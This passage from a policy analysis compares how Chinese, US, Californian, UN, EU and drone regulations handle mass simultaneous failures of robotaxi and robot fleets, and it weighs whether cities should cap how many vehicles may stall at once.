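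After the stoppage, Chinese authorities stopped issuing permits for driverless cars. They also barred existing operators from adding cars until they had analysed the failure, according to Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*. This temporary limit on fleet size also covered companies whose cars had not stopped, which was reasonable if those cars depended on remote servers in the same way. But Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's competitors, kept their existing cars on the road, so a lost connection could still have stopped as many of them as before.

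The authorities resumed issuing permits in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Tessier (2026) reports in *Robotaxis en Chine* that the new permits covered only testing and that each city first had to carry out its own safety review. Baidu's service was running again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after the stoppage, according to Ifeng Tech.

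### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026 China approved GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, or Level 4 systems, which do not (Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and sets a legal minimum for selling such vehicles in China (SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). The published final text covers remote assistance, among other topics, according to TechNode.

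Many of the requirements apply to individual vehicles, such as the rule that an automated system must drive at least as well as a qualified, attentive driver. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told Xinhua that a Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue should move to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. This is stricter than California's definition of a minimal risk condition, which mentions only the risk of a crash. But there may not be enough space for many cars to move out of the way at once. In the earlier kerb example, a square kilometre had room for about 43 cars, so the 44th could not meet this aim however well it drove.

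Under the standard, inspectors also check the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, and an independent laboratory then tests the vehicle on a track, on roads and in simulation, according to a ministry statement published by CCTV News.

The June draft required vehicles to respond sensibly using their own systems if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, Ifeng Tech reports. The final wording may differ. Such a clause would address the apparent cause of the Wuhan stoppage. Its effect on an overload like San Francisco's depends on whether a slow answer counts as a failure of remote assistance.

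National rules for the companies that operate these cars are less advanced. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative, lists planned standards for robotaxi services and for training remote safety officers, both of which the government has suspended. Work continues on a mandatory standard for sending data on safety events from vehicles to company platforms and a national platform. Regulators could use these data to see when many cars fail together. A draft revision of the road traffic law would let authorities order manufacturers to suspend the use of a risky automated system.

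### Shanghai's limits on remote staffing

Under measures in force in Shanghai since 30 October 2026, each test or demonstration car that runs without a safety officer on board needs its own remote safety officer by default. With permission, one remote officer can cover up to three cars. If a car breaks down and cannot continue, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*).

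Shanghai's staffing ratio is a fleet-level rule because the number of officers has to grow with the number of cars. Suppose every car asks for help at once and each request takes a minute. The last car would get its answer after three minutes with Shanghai's three cars per officer, and after 43 minutes with 43 cars per helper, Waymo's approximate ratio in February 2026. But Shanghai's ratio would be expensive for a large service, since a fleet of 4,000 cars would need more than 1,300 officers on duty. Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty for its 3,000 cars in February, though their job is different because they mostly advise cars and do not watch over each one.

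The 15-minute deadline applies to each car, so if 100 cars break down together, the company has to send staff to all of them within 15 minutes. It can comply only if it has enough crews for the largest stoppage that might occur.

Another of Shanghai's rules could cause a mass stoppage. Cars must send data continuously to a public platform, and operators must suspend their activities if the transmission fails. If the platform itself broke down, every company would have to suspend its cars at the same time. Letting the cars finish their trips and park would avoid most of the harm.

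The Pingshan district of Shenzhen generally requires each car to complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of demonstration driving on the proposed routes or in the proposed area before it can join a paid pilot. A fleet of 1,000 cars could have to drive a million kilometres in total. This driving can reveal a badly fitted sensor on one car, but it adds little evidence about how the fleet would cope with a blackout.

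### Recalls in the United States

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and no government agency has to approve a new car before it goes on sale. If a manufacturer later finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days, recall the affected vehicles and repair them for free.

Recalls suit shared software defects because a recall covers every vehicle with the defect. In a 1975 recall case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court ruled that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use. Under this test, a hundred failures in one afternoon count the same as a hundred over a year.

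Recall law is harder to apply to lost services and overloaded helpers. The law defines vehicle safety in terms of accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause, and an understaffed control room is not a defect in a car. NHTSA may take a broader view, since in its July 2026 letter it treated interference with emergency crews as a shortcoming of the cars themselves.

Recalls can be slow. If a manufacturer refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA has to investigate, announce an initial decision and let the company respond before it can order a recall. By contrast, the FAA can ground an aircraft type within a day.

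### California's rules for emergencies

California can act faster than NHTSA because robotaxi companies need its permits. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, which limited where they could drive but not how many Waymo could run.

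Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let emergency officials mark an area by sending a company an electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This emergency geofencing works well for a fire on one street. But in the December 2025 blackout, the marked area would have covered nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of cars would have had to leave through junctions with dead traffic lights.

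The DMV adopted its new rules in April 2026, four months after the blackout. They give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency crews. During the blackout, one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's line. Like Shanghai's 15-minute limit, the deadline applies to each call, but a company can meet it during a surge only if it has spare staff.

California sets no minimum ratio of remote staff to cars. A company's safety case must describe response times, but the company decides how many people it needs to achieve them. Waymo used the state utilities commission's definition of a stopped car that needs outside help when it reported 1,593 stops in the blackout. That definition applies to one car at a time, and the commission does not limit how many cars may be in that condition at once.

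### United Nations and European rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, and both require manufacturers to run audited management systems.

Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including an attack on a company's servers that disrupts shared services its vehicles rely on. The regulation does not cover a server that crashes without an attack, although the cars would stop in the same way.

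Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to identify the vehicles that will receive an update and assess whether it affects safety. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect against an update that installs correctly but contains a wrong instruction, as in Waymo's school-bus fault. The regulation also does not require staged release, so a manufacturer can send an update to every car at once.

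The UN adopted its first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that also includes China and the United States. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must consider adopting it but can decide against it.

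The manufacturer's duties continue after sale (China Daily). Monitoring covers every vehicle of a type, so it could reveal that many had failed together. In November 2026 seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, asked permission to start work on amendments. They aim to finish the first set of drafts by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

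The EU also limits how many driverless cars of one type a manufacturer can add each year. Since 2022 manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles for certain uses under a small-series scheme (Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019*), and the EU's general approval law caps a small series of passenger cars at 1,500 a year of one type. The cap exists because small-series vehicles are exempt from some ordinary requirements, not because of shared failures, and it doesn't limit how many of the cars operate in one city.

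### Machinery law and robot standards

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers industrial and mobile robots but not ordinary road vehicles. Under the regulation, supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery must be able to stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. Manufacturers must also protect safety functions against accidental or deliberate corruption.

Some fleets could count as one machine under the regulation. Its definition of machinery includes groups of machines that a company arranges and controls so that they "function as an integral whole". A thousand warehouse robots that follow one route planner arguably fit this definition, though robots from rival companies that merely share an aisle probably do not. Whoever assembles a fleet that fits has to assess the risks of the whole fleet, including collisions and jams between robots.

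Perlo and colleagues warn that the overlap between the machinery rules and the EU's AI Act makes the requirements confusing. They favour industry-led standards to provide clarity until legislation catches up. Such standards already exist for mobile robots, and some address fleets. The US standard R15.08-2 covers the installation of industrial mobile robots at a site, singly or as a fleet. It requires a risk assessment of the installation, which covers interactions that a test of one robot would miss. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, covers the trucks and the systems they belong to, but its main protections, such as detecting people and braking in time, apply to each truck individually.

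VDA 5050, a German industry specification, lets one control system direct mobile robots from several manufacturers. It standardises messages but does not set safety limits. It can prevent some conflicts between robots because the control system tracks where each one is going, but it also makes them all depend on that system.

Humanoids fit existing standards poorly. An industrial arm can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors, but a humanoid falls over if it does the same. The standards body ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must keep their balance. In a fleet, a single stop command could make 50 humanoids fall.

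US drone rules set the clearest limits on the number of vehicles. A pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one commercial drone at a time, as in a drone show. In August 2025 the FAA proposed limiting package-delivery companies to 100 active drones under the simpler of two new approvals. Companies with larger fleets would need a certificate and a safety management system.

| Rule | One unit | Company's process | Fleet |
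|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Driving standard; leaves traffic when it cannot continue | Safety management and testing | No number |
| Shanghai's measures | Staff sent within 15 minutes | Approval for major software changes | At most three cars per remote officer |
| US recall law | Free repair of defects | Report within five working days | Covers every affected vehicle |
| California's rules | Stop that lowers crash risk | Safety case | Two minutes to direct the fleet away from an area |
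| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Recovery from a failed update | Audited management systems | No number |
| EU small-series approval | Technical requirements | Safety management | 1,500 cars of one type a year |
| R15.08-2 | Limits set for the site | Risk assessment | Covers fleets, but gives no number |
| FAA drone rules | Height and speed | Pilot licensing | One drone per pilot without a waiver |

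### Whether to limit simultaneous failures

None of these rules limits how many units may fail at once, and neither does the FAA's fleet guideline for aircraft.

A limit for robotaxis could follow the Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, under which an accident ten times as large should be a hundred times less likely. If a city accepted ten cars blocking traffic for more than ten minutes once a month, it would accept 100 cars doing so only about once every eight years.

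The best argument for such a limit is that a company can meet every per-unit rule and still bring a district's traffic to a halt. Robotaxi companies also pay for little of the harm that blocked streets cause, so they have less reason to prevent it than the city does. A limit on the result would let each company choose the cheapest remedy, whether that is more helpers, separate servers or cars that pull over by themselves. A staffing ratio like Shanghai's forces companies to hire people even if better software would work as well.

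Critics can reply that nobody could check whether a company complies. A city would need about 25 years without a stoppage to show with 95% confidence that one happens no more than once in eight years, and the company would have changed its software hundreds of times by then. Counting stopped cars is also difficult, as Waymo's objections to the blackout count show.

A city could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what happens after a failure instead of how often failures occur. For example, a company could disconnect 200 cars at three in the morning and count those still in a traffic lane two minutes later. If ten remained, the rate would be 5%. At that rate, about 60 of Waymo's more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco would be left in a lane. A drill at night would miss the shortage of kerb space by day, and it would test only one trigger, a lost connection. But it would take an hour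 instead of 25 years, and the company could repeat it after a major update.

A badly designed limit could also make individual cars more dangerous. If companies pay for every stop, they have a reason to program cars to keep moving when stopping would be safer. Counting only cars that stay stopped in a traffic lane for several minutes would reduce this incentive, but companies would still be responsible for some stops they could not prevent, such as those caused by a collapsed bridge.

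A serious objection to limits on fleet size is that they would lead to more ordinary crashes. Halving Waymo's fleet for a year would cause about 20 more serious-injury crashes if its passengers rode with average human drivers instead. Stoppages would have to do a great deal of harm to justify such a limit. The objection is much weaker against a limit on cars left in traffic lanes, because a company could comply without running fewer cars.

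A limit on stopped cars, like a limit on cars per area, would have to cover all companies together, because one network failure could stop several fleets. A city could divide the limit among the companies, but the first company to arrive would probably argue for the largest share, and a new competitor with safer cars might get none.
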